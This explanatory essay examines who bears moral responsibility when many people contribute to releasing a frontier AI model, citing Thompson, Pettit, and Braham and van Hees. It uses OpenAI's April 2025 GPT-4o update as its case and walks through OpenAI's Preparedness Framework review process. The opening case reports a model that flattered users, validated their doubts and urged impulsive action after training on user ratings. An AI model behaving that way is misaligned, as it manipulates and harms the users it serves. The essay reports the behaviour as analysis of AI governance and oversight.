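# The problem of many hands in decisions to release frontier AI models

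## What is the problem of many hands, and what is a release decision?

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome that many people in an organisation helped to produce. It arises in governments, banks and oil companies, and also when a company decides whether to release a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Researchers train the model, safety staff test it, policy and legal staff review the plans, executives approve the launch and boards oversee the executives. Governments now play a part too. The release decision covers whether to make the model available outside its developer, whether to offer it to everyone or only to selected users, and on what conditions.

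OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT is a useful example because it was small and the company explained it at some length. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out a new version of its GPT-4o model on 25 April that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

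Engineers had prepared many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes, and one new ingredient was a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have done the damage. Testers ran the standard evaluations, which did not measure sycophancy, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI then tried a handful of candidates with a small number of users. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users preferred a version staff came to call HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and the product team cared a lot about how often people came back. Model Behavior,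 the team in charge of the chatbot's tone, tried HH by hand and said that it felt off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". By Sunday 27 April the company had decided to withdraw it.

Nobody's part in this looks like the cause. The engineers made changes that seemed sensible one at a time, the testers ran the tests they had, and Model Behavior raised a doubt but didn't have the final say. Someone weighed that doubt against the metrics, but OpenAI wrote only that "we decided to launch the model", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the metrics outweighed the testers' impressions without naming who made that choice. Neither account mentions lawyers. Even the staff who explained the failure in public gave different causes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes one model designer who blamed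 the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, and the head of Model Behavior, who blamed the handling of user feedback. Both may be right, but their explanations point to different people as responsible.

The accounts also conflict on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had opened a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss it. If the employees are right, the decision to overrule the team is harder to justify.

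### Where the idea comes from

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to the decisions of a modern state that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Writers on political ethics had mostly considered a lone leader deciding whether to do wrong for the public good. Thompson held that the usual responses, which place responsibility on the person at the top of the hierarchy or spread it over the whole group, both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each official by what that person had caused and chosen, and to examine the excuses that officials offer.

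Nearly four decades later, Thompson (2017) took up the same problem in complex organisations in *Designing Responsibility*. He argues that if we hold individuals responsible, some will suffer for outcomes they could not have prevented, while others "take responsibility" and lose nothing by it. If we hold only the organisation responsible, everyone inside it is equally guilty or equally excused. This unfairness also gives people less reason to act carefully, because the consequences for them bear little relation to what they did.

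Some philosophers use the term more narrowly. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a book by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart reserves it for responsibility voids, where one can reasonably hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any member responsible. The wider use also covers cases where an individual is responsible but outsiders cannot find out who. The difference matters for AI releases because disclosure would identify a hidden decision-maker but would not help where no individual is responsible. From the published record, the April 2025 update could be either kind of case.

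The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem to computing in 1996, in an article called *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients. Nissenbaum listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability, and Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, explain what each of them hides:

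- Many hands hides who caused a harm, because the events closest to a failure are often far from the people whose decisions led to it.
- "Bugs" hide fault. Once programmers treat errors as a natural hazard of software, no particular error counts as anybody's bad work.
- The computer as scapegoat hides the person who ought to answer, since people tend to stop looking once they have blamed the machine.
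- Ownership without liability cuts the link between blame and consequences: a company sells the software and disclaims the harm in its terms of service.

After the April update, OpenAI said that its tests "won't catch everything", which is close to the barrier of bugs. But the company also conceded fault by calling the launch "the wrong call".

Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, applied the argument to machine learning, where separate groups frame the task, gather the data, train the model, deploy it and monitor it. These groups often build on a model that many people elsewhere have already worked on. More recently, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) applied the argument to AI systems that act for their users with little supervision. It argued that rules relying on disclosure by providers do not adequately deal with such fragmented responsibility.

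### What "responsible" can mean

People who argue about who is responsible for a release often mean different things by "responsible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that moral responsibility overlaps with causality, role, accountability, liability and blameworthiness. For release decisions, four meanings need to be distinguished.

Someone may have *caused* the outcome, in the sense that it would not have happened without what they did or failed to do. The engineers who added the ratings signal probably meet that test, and perhaps the users who pressed the buttons do too. Thompson points out that being one cause among many does not make a person the most important cause, let alone morally responsible for the whole result.

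Someone may have had a *duty*, whether or not they did anything. Someone may also *owe an answer*. Cooper and colleagues take from the political scientist Mark Bovens the idea that accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum, such as an oversight committee or a government agency. The actor must explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which can question them, judge them and possibly impose sanctions. A corporate officer can owe an answer solely because of their position, even if other people did the harm. Finally, someone may *deserve blame*, which requires that they acted wrongly and cannot fairly plead ignorance or compulsion. If a subordinate botches a test, an executive may owe an answer for it without deserving blame, while the subordinate may deserve blame but never be questioned.

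Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring something about or to prevent it. Backward-looking responsibility is being open to blame, or owing an answer, for something that has happened. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, van de Poel and his co-authors describe a version of the many-hands problem for each sense of responsibility they distinguish, including forward-looking ones. The forward-looking version is easy to miss because nothing has gone wrong yet. Before April 2025, OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, and work on sycophancy tests had begun. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Many people at OpenAI could have pressed for a sycophancy test as a condition of launch, but it is not clear from either account that this was anyone's job.

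### The stages of a release

Researchers and engineers start shaping what users will get long before anyone sets a launch date, through the choices they make in training. At OpenAI, they train a general model on examples of ideal answers, then have it produce its own answers and score them with various reward signals. The weight they give each signal shapes how the model behaves, so much of the April failure was already in place before testing began.

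Evaluation staff then run capability tests to measure what the model can do. For major launches, red teamers from inside and outside the company also attack the model to find ways to misuse it. The developer's safety framework applies at this stage. It is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, what safeguards they require and who decides. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the point at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Nine also commit to holding a model back if its safeguards are not ready. All twelve address accountability, which METR describes as intentions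 to set up oversight.

A framework assigns work only on the dangers it lists. OpenAI's framework covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not flattery.

Safety engineers then build safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or restricting who may use it, while security staff protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft. Next, senior safety staff, usually with policy and legal colleagues, review the results and judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Someone must accept this risk if the model is to be released. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places this judgement within risk evaluation, where an organisation compares a risk with criteria it set beforehand. The paper treats accepting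 a risk and deciding to deploy as separate topics, which is sensible because a company can find a risk tolerable and still have other reasons to wait.

An executive or a committee decides whether to approve a release. The decision owner is the identifiable person who has the authority to approve or refuse it, and whom others can ask afterwards to justify the choice. After approval, product managers and engineers usually widen access gradually, and other staff monitor what happens. What they find depends on what they were told to look for. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. If the release goes badly, executives and engineers restrict or withdraw the model.

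Real releases are less orderly than this. Developers go back to training when a model falls short, and OpenAI gave HH to a small group of users before it decided to launch, so for those users the release came before the decision.

"Release" covers several different acts. Under limited access, selected customers or testers can use the model. Under general access, anyone can use it through an app or a programming interface, while the model stays on servers the developer controls. Publishing the weights goes furthest, because anyone can then copy the model, alter it and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Staff may use a model inside the company well before any outsider sees it, and some dangers, such as theft of the weights or a model that speeds up AI research, can arise before release. Some frameworks therefore also require safeguards during development,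 regardless of launch plans.

### Four powers over a release

People who "have a say" in a release may hold any of four powers, and much confusion comes from treating one as another.

| Power | What the holder can do | If the holder does nothing | The April 2025 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Put a finding or recommendation to whoever decides | The decision proceeds without it | Model Behavior said that HH felt off |
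| Approve | Permit the release | The release waits | OpenAI wrote "we" and gave no name |
| Veto | Stop a release that others want | The release goes ahead | Some safety tests could block a launch; OpenAI did not say who enforced them |
| Reverse | Withdraw or restrict a model already in use | The model stays in use | "The company", by Sunday 27 April |

Approval and veto are the easiest to mix up, since a refusal from either holder stops the release. The difference is that a release needs the approver's yes, but it can go ahead if a veto holder stays silent. The approver has therefore made a decision that others can ask about, while a veto holder who never acts can truthfully say afterwards that someone else made the choice. Words like "sign-off", "review" and "oversight" fit any of the four powers. One can tell which power a reviewer holds by asking what happens when the reviewer says no.

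Before the April update, whether a bad test result could block a launch at OpenAI depended on what the test measured. Results from the safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users could block one. Tests for hallucination and deception served more to track progress, and the hand-testers' impressions were only something to weigh. After the update failed, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. This moves the testers' findings from advice towards a veto, but someone still has to read them and decide to block the launch, and OpenAI did not say who that would be.

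Whether a developer can reverse a release depends on the form of the release and on which earlier version it can restore. GPT-4o ran on servers that OpenAI controlled, so the company could change the model's instructions late on Sunday night and complete a full rollback in about 24 hours from Monday. The version it restored, which staff called GG, was one of those that Altman soon described as "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Withdrawing HH was therefore also a decision to release GG again to hundreds of millions of people, and neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries name the person who made that decision.

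## If many people contributed to a harmful release, is anyone morally responsible?

If OpenAI published every message and meeting note from the days before it launched HH, readers would learn who weighed the testers' doubts against the metrics. They could still disagree about whether that person, or anyone else, was morally responsible for what the model did to its users. Dennis Thompson holds that several people are usually responsible, each for part of what happened, while the philosopher Philip Pettit holds that in some cases only the company is. Much of the dispute is about which excuses to accept from someone who did one job among many.

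### Blaming the top and blaming everyone

The simplest rule blames whoever is highest in the chain of command, which for a release usually means the chief executive. Outsiders can apply the rule without knowing how the company works inside, and it gives the chief executive a reason to watch everyone below. But it tends to end inquiries too early, because, as Thompson (2014) points out in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the search for other responsible people often stops once a leader "takes responsibility". Volkswagen's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned soon after the company's cheating on emissions tests came to light in September 2015. According to Quartz's *When a company does something wrong*, he accepted responsibility but denied wrongdoing, which left open who had done the wrong.

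The second easy answer is that everyone who took part is to blame. *Who Is Responsible* makes a strong case for it. If several people stone a victim to death, each counts on the others' stones much as a gunman counts on the mechanism of the gun, so each is as responsible as a lone killer would be. The essay extends this even to a million people who each knowingly add a grain of sand, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for the death. But the argument depends on people knowing what they are contributing to. Most people who work on a release think they are helping to ship something useful, and how much they know about its dangers varies widely.

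Thompson objects that blaming everyone equally erases distinctions we ordinarily make. Wikisum's *Thompson*, archived student notes on the 1980 article, gives the example that we usually consider officials who protest against a bad policy less responsible than those who keep quiet. At OpenAI, equal blame would treat the testers who said that HH felt off the same as whoever overruled them.

Blaming only the organisation has a similar defect, and it still affects individuals, because members bear much of any penalty and particular officials have to carry out the reforms. Thompson doesn't object to fining companies, but he thinks it is a mistake to hold only the company responsible. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals, and found a "failure of imagination" and information that "was not shared". Thompson points out that someone trying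 to repair the system could not learn from these findings who had failed to share what, or which jobs to redesign.

Thompson's alternative is personal responsibility. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions were a cause of it, and insofar as they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The first criterion sets a threshold, while the second also allows for degrees of responsibility. These degrees need not add up to a fixed total. In *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) notes that one official can be more responsible than another without each owing the proportionate share of compensation that the law might require.

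The criteria work better when we describe the outcome narrowly. Hundreds of people contributed to the outcome "ChatGPT harmed vulnerable users", and none of them looks decisive. Far fewer contributed to "OpenAI launched HH without a sycophancy test and against the impressions of its own testers". In Thompson's example, perhaps no one person caused all the environmental harm of the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. An oil executive who neglected a duty may count as one of the most important causes, even if the workers on the rig contributed more physically.

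Thompson concedes that even after we have blamed everyone as much as they deserve, the harm can still be much larger than the sum of their faults. A few people who each made a modest misjudgement may have exposed hundreds of millions of users to a harmful model, and it would be unfair to blame any of them as if they had intended the whole result.

### The excuses

Nearly everyone involved in a harmful release can offer an excuse, so personal responsibility is useful only to the extent that our tests can separate valid excuses from invalid ones.

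An evaluator who signs a thin test report might say that the manager would otherwise have found someone else to sign it. This is often true in organisations, because one employee can usually replace another. Thompson replies that each colleague who might have signed instead could make the same excuse, which would leave nobody responsible for the signed report. Thompson therefore widens the causal test, following the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An act counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing no other act would have been enough to produce that outcome.

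Chief executives can make a version of this excuse too, by saying that a rival would have released an equally dangerous model within weeks. Some safety frameworks let a company adjust its safeguards when rivals release models. A rival's imminent release can affect whether the company's own release was justified, because it changes how much harm the company could have prevented by waiting. But it doesn't rule out the executive's approval as a cause of the harm.

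"Someone else would have done worse" is a better defence, because it offers a justification. Thompson's example, according to Wikisum, is Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer who stayed in his post to keep out a successor who would do more harm. A safety lead who stays at a company they think reckless might reason the same way. The defence is only as good as the evidence that the lead's presence made a difference, for example by delaying a launch or strengthening a safeguard.

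Lawyers and policy staff are more likely to say that they only gave advice, and that someone else then made a free choice. Wikisum reports that Thompson sometimes accepts this excuse, and that an adviser's culpability depends on how much influence the adviser had. If an executive routinely approves whatever the legal team clears, the legal team can't use the executive's approval as an excuse. A related excuse, "it's not my job", works for people whose jobs are remote from the decision. It would probably work for an engineer who maintains the billing system, but less well for one who noticed that a safety filter was failing and told nobody.

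Ignorance is the natural excuse for executives, who see summaries of other people's work. Thompson rejects this excuse if the ignorance was negligent or deliberate, as when a leader arranges not to hear bad news. An executive can be negligent if mistakes of a certain kind were probable, even if the particular mistake was hard to foresee. Any competent manager should know, for instance, that strong pressure to finish quickly makes it likely that someone will compromise on safety. A chief executive who cuts the testing period in half therefore can't plead ignorance just because nobody told them which test was dropped.

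The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes tracing, another way to answer the plea. A person who lacked the relevant knowledge at the time may still be responsible because of an earlier moment when they met all the conditions. Whoever approved HH may not have known how sycophantic it was. One would then ask who had earlier decided which tests a launch required, and what that person knew about sycophancy, given that a rival had built a test for it in 2022.

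Finally, people say they were compelled to act, but officials who say "I had no choice" rarely mean it literally. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses between those two options. Suppose a safety lead can't move a launch date that the executives have announced. The lead can still write that the tests are incomplete, recommend a release to selected users only, or refuse to endorse the launch. We should judge the lead by what they did with those options, and also judge the executives for limiting them.

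### Bovens's four models

The political scientist Mark Bovens compared four models of responsibility in *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998). Two of them match the easy answers that Thompson rejects, and one matches Thompson's own answer. The corporate model treats the organisation itself as a person.

| Model | Who answers | After a harmful release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate | The organisation, as a single person | The company pays and reforms | Those who made the decision may lose nothing |
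| Hierarchical | The person at the top, for everyone | The chief executive answers for all staff | The top may have had little knowledge or control |
| Collective | Every member, for the whole | Anyone who worked on the model is open to blame | Objectors fare no better than culprits |
| Individual | Each person, for their own contribution | Evaluators, reviewers and executives answer separately | Outsiders must find out who did what |

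Outsiders can apply the first three models with little more than the company's name, its organisation chart or its staff list. The individual model is the fairest, but it requires records of who knew what and who approved what, which the company holds. This probably helps explain why public arguments about AI releases so often become arguments about a company or its chief executive, even among people who would prefer something more precise.

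Bovens puts most hope in the individual model of responsibility, but only if employees have real freedom to act on their own judgement. Blaming an evaluator for going along with a bad release would be unfair if the only alternative was losing their career. The models of responsibility can also apply together. A court could fine the company, a board could dismiss the executive, and colleagues could criticise the engineer who hid a result.

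### When the group is responsible and no member is

Bovens and Thompson both assume that a careful inquiry will usually find responsible individuals. Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart study responsibility voids, where the group is responsible for an outcome but no member is. An accident that the group could not have foreseen or prevented is not a void, because the group isn't responsible for it either.

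According to Quartz, the paper uses five conditions to decide whether someone is responsible, and dividing up the work can undermine them in different ways.

- **Knowledge.** The person knew, or could have known, that something might go wrong. Suppose an evaluator knows that a model is good at finding software flaws, while a security engineer knows that outsiders could easily steal its weights. Neither knows both facts, so neither can foresee that thieves will soon have a capable hacking tool. The company, which employs both, could have put the facts together.
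- **Causality.** The person helped to bring about the harm, or failed to prevent it. If three teams each weaken a safeguard a little and any two of the changes would be enough to break it, each team can truthfully say that the safeguard would have broken anyway.
- **Freedom to act.** The person could have done otherwise. The evaluator has no authority to delay the launch. The executive has that authority but can't personally repeat the tests.
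- **Wrongdoing.** The person did something wrong. Each team may meet its own reasonable standard even though the standards leave a gap between them. In April 2025, every change to GPT-4o had looked beneficial when OpenAI's engineers considered it alone.
- **Capacity.** The person is capable of responsible action, unlike a small child. Dividing work among competent adults leaves this condition intact. It fails only where a step passes to something that is not a moral agent, such as an automated system that grades test results, and even then someone chose to rely on the system.

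Causality is the easiest of these requirements to fix. *Responsibility beyond Control* (Van de Poel and Sand, 2023) discusses a case in which three people, unaware of each other, each pour a dose of a substance into a lake, and two doses are enough to poison it. No single person made a difference, because the other two doses would have sufficed, yet it seems wrong to conclude that none of them is responsible. Van de Poel and Sand suggest a weaker requirement, that the person's act would have made the difference in at least one scenario. Each polluter meets it, since each dose would have been decisive if one of the others had not poured theirs. They admit that this version may be too weak, but something like it would deal with the case of the three teams and their safeguard.

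A void also requires that every member fail at least one condition, though not necessarily the same one. For example, the evaluator may lack freedom while the executive lacks knowledge. If even one person meets all five conditions, there is no void. It is therefore hard to argue that a void exists in a company where someone with the authority to refuse has read all the reports. If that person chose not to read them, Thompson's point about negligent ignorance applies.

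Even if nobody deserves blame for a release, several people may still owe an explanation. Van de Poel and Sand argue that we may ask someone to account for an outcome as long as we reasonably suspect they had control over it. Asking is still appropriate if the person turns out to have a good excuse.

### Three reviewers and a model nobody wants to release

The most rigorous argument for voids comes from how groups vote. Suppose a company requires sound tests, effective safeguards, and adequate security before it releases a model. Three specialists vote on whether each requirement is met, and the company releases the model if all three pass by majority. Each specialist doubts that the requirement in their own field is met but accepts that the other two are.

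| | Tests sound? | Safeguards hold? | Security adequate? | Should we release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing specialist | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safeguards specialist | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Security specialist | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (0–3) |

Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the rule approves the model. But all three specialists think the company should not release it, because each believes it fails one of the necessary conditions. If the company had asked them to vote directly on the release, they would have rejected it unanimously.

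The unanimous version of this pattern is uncommon if doubts arise at random. If every reviewer has the same chance of doubting each condition, independently of everything else, it is most likely when that chance is one in three, and it then occurs about 2% of the time. With the same chance of doubt, however, about one time in five the rule approves a model that at least two of the three reviewers oppose. Doubts on a safety panel are also unlikely to be random, because specialists know the weak points of their own field and tend to trust colleagues about the rest. This produces the pattern in the table.

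The difficulty extends beyond this voting rule. In a 2002 article, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit considered groups that must judge several logically connected propositions. They proved that no procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual views, give all members equal weight, treat all propositions alike, and always produce complete and consistent judgements for the group. If this panel decided every question by majority vote, including the final one, it would conclude that all three conditions hold, that the company should release the model if they do, and that the company should not release it. To stay consistent, the panel must let some of its judgements differ from what most of its members think.

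List and Pettit conclude that a group can have judgements of its own, which one can't infer from its members' judgements on the same question. The group's judgements still depend entirely on what its members believe and on the rule that combines their votes, so this doesn't require a mysterious collective mind.

Pettit used the same kind of case in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) to argue that companies themselves can be morally responsible. In Pettit's view, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can understand the choice and get evidence about it, and has enough control to act on its judgement. A company with a working review process can meet all three requirements, because it chooses whether to release a model, can collect evidence on what the model might do, and can act on the panel's verdict.

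In Pettit's own example, reproduced in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009), three co-workers decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device by voting separately on whether the danger is serious, whether the device works and whether the loss of pay is bearable. Each vote passes, although all three workers oppose the sacrifice. Pettit argues that their spouses, who think the result unfair, can reasonably blame only the group, because each worker was against the sacrifice and may not have been able to see where the procedure would lead. He adds that if we never blame groups in such cases, people have an incentive to organise themselves so that they benefit from harmful decisions without anyone being held responsible.

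Holding a company responsible could help individuals avoid blame. A chief executive could say that the company made the decision, pay a fine with shareholders' money and carry on. Pettit replies, in an argument developed with List in *Group Agency* (2011), that the company's responsibility is additional to that of its members. People who designed the procedure, took part in it or carried out its decision can each be responsible for what they did in that role. The company is responsible for whatever remains when their excuses are good ones. This is logically convincing, but in practice an investigator who has already won a settlement from the company may lose interest in its members.

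### Why voids may be rare

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees think Pettit reached his conclusion too quickly. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if the person chose autonomously, the choice was a causal factor, and the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

For causation they use the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). An act is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without that act. If a panel approves security by three votes to none, no single vote was needed. But two votes were enough and one was not, so each vote was a necessary part of a sufficient pair, and all three voters were causes.

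For the third requirement, they define a strategy's "avoidance potential" as roughly the probability that someone who follows it will not be a cause of the outcome. A person who contributed to a harm is responsible if they had a reasonable alternative with a higher avoidance potential than what they did, even if that alternative was not certain to prevent the harm.

The specialists on the panel pass the causal test. Between them they cast six yes votes, and changing any one of those votes to a no would have stopped the release, so each specialist could have blocked the model alone. Whether they are responsible depends on whether it would have been reasonable to vote strategically, by voting no on a condition they believed was satisfied. Braham and van Hees leave this open in the 2009 paper. If strategic voting is not a reasonable option, nobody is responsible and Pettit is right. If it always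 is, everyone is responsible. Braham and van Hees add that we may be more reluctant to expect strategic voting from people chosen for their expertise, who are supposed to report what they believe about the facts.

That reservation matters for AI releases because a false vote can mislead people later. If a testing specialist declares security inadequate just to stop a launch that worries them for another reason, the company's record of its own security becomes false, and the people who rely on it may fix the wrong problem. But reviewers can oppose a release without misreporting. The testing specialist could vote honestly on all three conditions and then tell the executive who acts on the verdict that the whole panel opposes the release. Or the specialists could compare their overall views before anyone counts the votes. When either option is open, a responsibility void remains only if the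 reviewers could not have known how their votes would combine. That excuse may be reasonable at a panel's first meeting, but it is much weaker after the panel has used the same rule for a year.

Braham and van Hees report that another philosopher, Frank Hindriks, questions the excuse on different grounds. He argues that voting for what is true is always reasonable, so we can hold people to account for their errors. Suppose thieves steal the released model's weights after the testing and safeguards specialists voted that security was adequate and the security specialist voted that it was not. If the other two had no good reason to overrule the expert, their sincerity is not much of a defence.

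The theft also illustrates fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Braham and van Hees think this is the usual situation. All three specialists helped bring about the release, but only two helped bring about the finding that security was adequate. *Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2018) gives the example of a hiring committee that appoints Ben, a social choice theorist, after the chair breaks a tie. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the appointment. A member who voted for Alice, another social choice theorist, shares responsibility for the appointment of someone in that field but not for the appointment of a man. The reverse is true of a member who voted for Charlie, a male econometrician.

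Braham and van Hees then prove that fragmentation is hard to avoid. They consider three properties of a decision procedure:

- It is *complete* if it never produces a void, so that for every feature of every outcome at least one person is responsible.
- It is *uniform* if everyone who is responsible for anything is responsible for exactly the same features.
- It is *dictatorial* if one person can force any of the possible outcomes, whatever the others do.

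Braham and van Hees prove that any procedure that is both complete and uniform is dictatorial. A company that gives several people real power over a release must therefore accept that its procedure can produce voids, fragmentation or both. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation, because a void lets culpable managers go free. They acknowledge, though, that fragmented responsibility is opaque to outsiders and lets people who want to avoid blame argue endlessly about whose part mattered more. Anyone who proposes a single named decision owner has to deal with this trade-off.

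The theorem is limited because it counts any grouping of possible outcomes as a feature, even those nobody cares about. It also shows only that voids or fragmentation can occur, not how often, so a panel may go for years without producing either.

The claim that voids are rare also has limits. Braham and van Hees argued in earlier work that voids are unlikely in committees, partly because they consider strategic voting a reasonable option. By 2018 they admitted that this argument is not very convincing outside committees. In their counterexample, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither could have chosen a strategy with a better chance of success, so neither is responsible for the failure to meet.

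Separate teams do much of the work on a release, and this kind of failure is easier to imagine there than a voting paradox. An evaluation team might skip a test because it expects the safeguards team to block the dangerous use, while the safeguards team builds no block because no danger showed up in the evaluations. If each team had good reason for its assumption, nobody may be to blame for the gap. Unlike the two friends, though, colleagues can usually check with each other.

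### What each view asks of four people

In a hypothetical case, a company allowed three days for tests that needed two weeks, missed a dangerous ability and released the model. An evaluator ran the tests, a safety lead wrote the recommendation, the chief executive approved the release, and a director sat on the board.

Blaming only the top excuses the evaluator, while blaming everyone equally makes the evaluator as guilty as the chief executive. Thompson would judge the evaluator by what they knew and wrote down. Someone who reported that three days were too few has a good defence, but someone who let the report look complete does not. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Restoring Responsibility*, Thompson's standard for junior officials is what an average official could have accomplished in the circumstances. Pettit could hold both the company responsible for the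 release and the evaluator responsible for the report. Braham and van Hees would reach a similar result by separating the features of the outcome. The evaluator may be responsible for the misleading evidence even if refusing to sign would not have changed the launch.

The safety lead sees several teams' work and so can less easily plead ignorance than the evaluator. Thompson would not accept "I only advised" from a lead whose recommendations the chief executive always follows. If the lead is one vote on a panel, Pettit's argument may absolve them of responsibility for the final decision, but only if they voted sincerely and could not foresee the procedure's outcome. Braham and van Hees would ask whether the lead had a reasonable alternative, and a safety lead normally does, such as a written objection to the release as a whole. Under the collective model, the lead gets no credit for having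 made that objection.

Under the hierarchical model, the chief executive is responsible for everything, including failures that a subordinate concealed. Thompson would hold the executive responsible on narrower grounds that are harder to dispute, namely that the executive approved the release and should have known that three days of testing would probably miss something. If nobody below the executive can block a launch and the executive can overrule every recommendation, Braham and van Hees would regard the executive as the dictator in their theorem, someone who could have forced a different outcome whatever the others did. Pettit's position does little to excuse the executive, who designed or kept the procedure and also enacted its result.

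The director probably never saw the test results, so it may be unfair to blame them for the missed ability. They would still be to blame under the collective model, but under the hierarchical model only if the board counts as the top. Thompson would examine the director's responsibility for the organisation's design, which falls on people who knew a process was defective, could have changed it, and didn't. A director who knew that launch dates regularly cut testing short, and had the votes to change this, is responsible for failing to do so. Pettit would add that someone must make the company fit to answer for its decisions, which is partly the board's job.

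The director's duty also begins before any harm occurs. Van de Poel and Sand use the political theorist Robert Goodin's account of what it means to see to it that something happens. The responsible person must be satisfied that a process exists to bring it about, check from time to time that the process still works, and change it if it doesn't. A director can do this without running any tests personally, but does have to ask how long the tests took.

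## Who takes the final decision at OpenAI and Anthropic?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on who makes the final decision about a dangerous model. At OpenAI, it is the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive who carries out the company's safety framework. But both sets of rules leave these people a lot of discretion and cover only a short list of catastrophic dangers.

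### One model's path through OpenAI's framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) appears to still be in force. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of risk. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

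Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, and plans to sell access to it. Staff first run automated tests. OpenAI has decided in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. Staff test a version that rarely refuses requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get the model to do. They then compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from different parts of the company.

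SAG can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack by human experts or a study by an outside laboratory. SAG considers how reliable the tests were as well as the scores, so two careful groups could reach different conclusions from the same report. In this case, SAG finds that the model has reached High.

The model now needs a Safeguards Report. Staff list the ways it could cause severe harm, such as a criminal tricking it into writing an attack, or the model attacking a system nobody told it to attack. For each, they describe the safeguards and how well they worked in tests. They also estimate the residual risk and note any weaknesses in the evidence.

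SAG can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or different conditions of release. None of these options is a plain recommendation never to release the model, although the third could amount to one for as long as the safeguards fall short. OpenAI also wants SAG's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That instruction will probably make reviewers more inclined to attach conditions to a launch than to oppose it.

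If SAG's members disagree, for example over whether to release a model to everyone or only to vetted security firms, the chair makes any final decision the group needs. The voting paradox that worries List and Pettit therefore need not arise, and one person answers for the recommendation. OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate, so identifying that person depends on its keeping a record of who was chairing.

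The chair recommends vetted firms only. The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which can reject it and release the model to everyone.

### Who "OpenAI Leadership" is

An appendix to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "Leadership" as one person, either the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes "all final decisions", including accepting any residual risk and deciding whether to deploy. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of version 2, describes the same division of labour, in which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises and Leadership approves.

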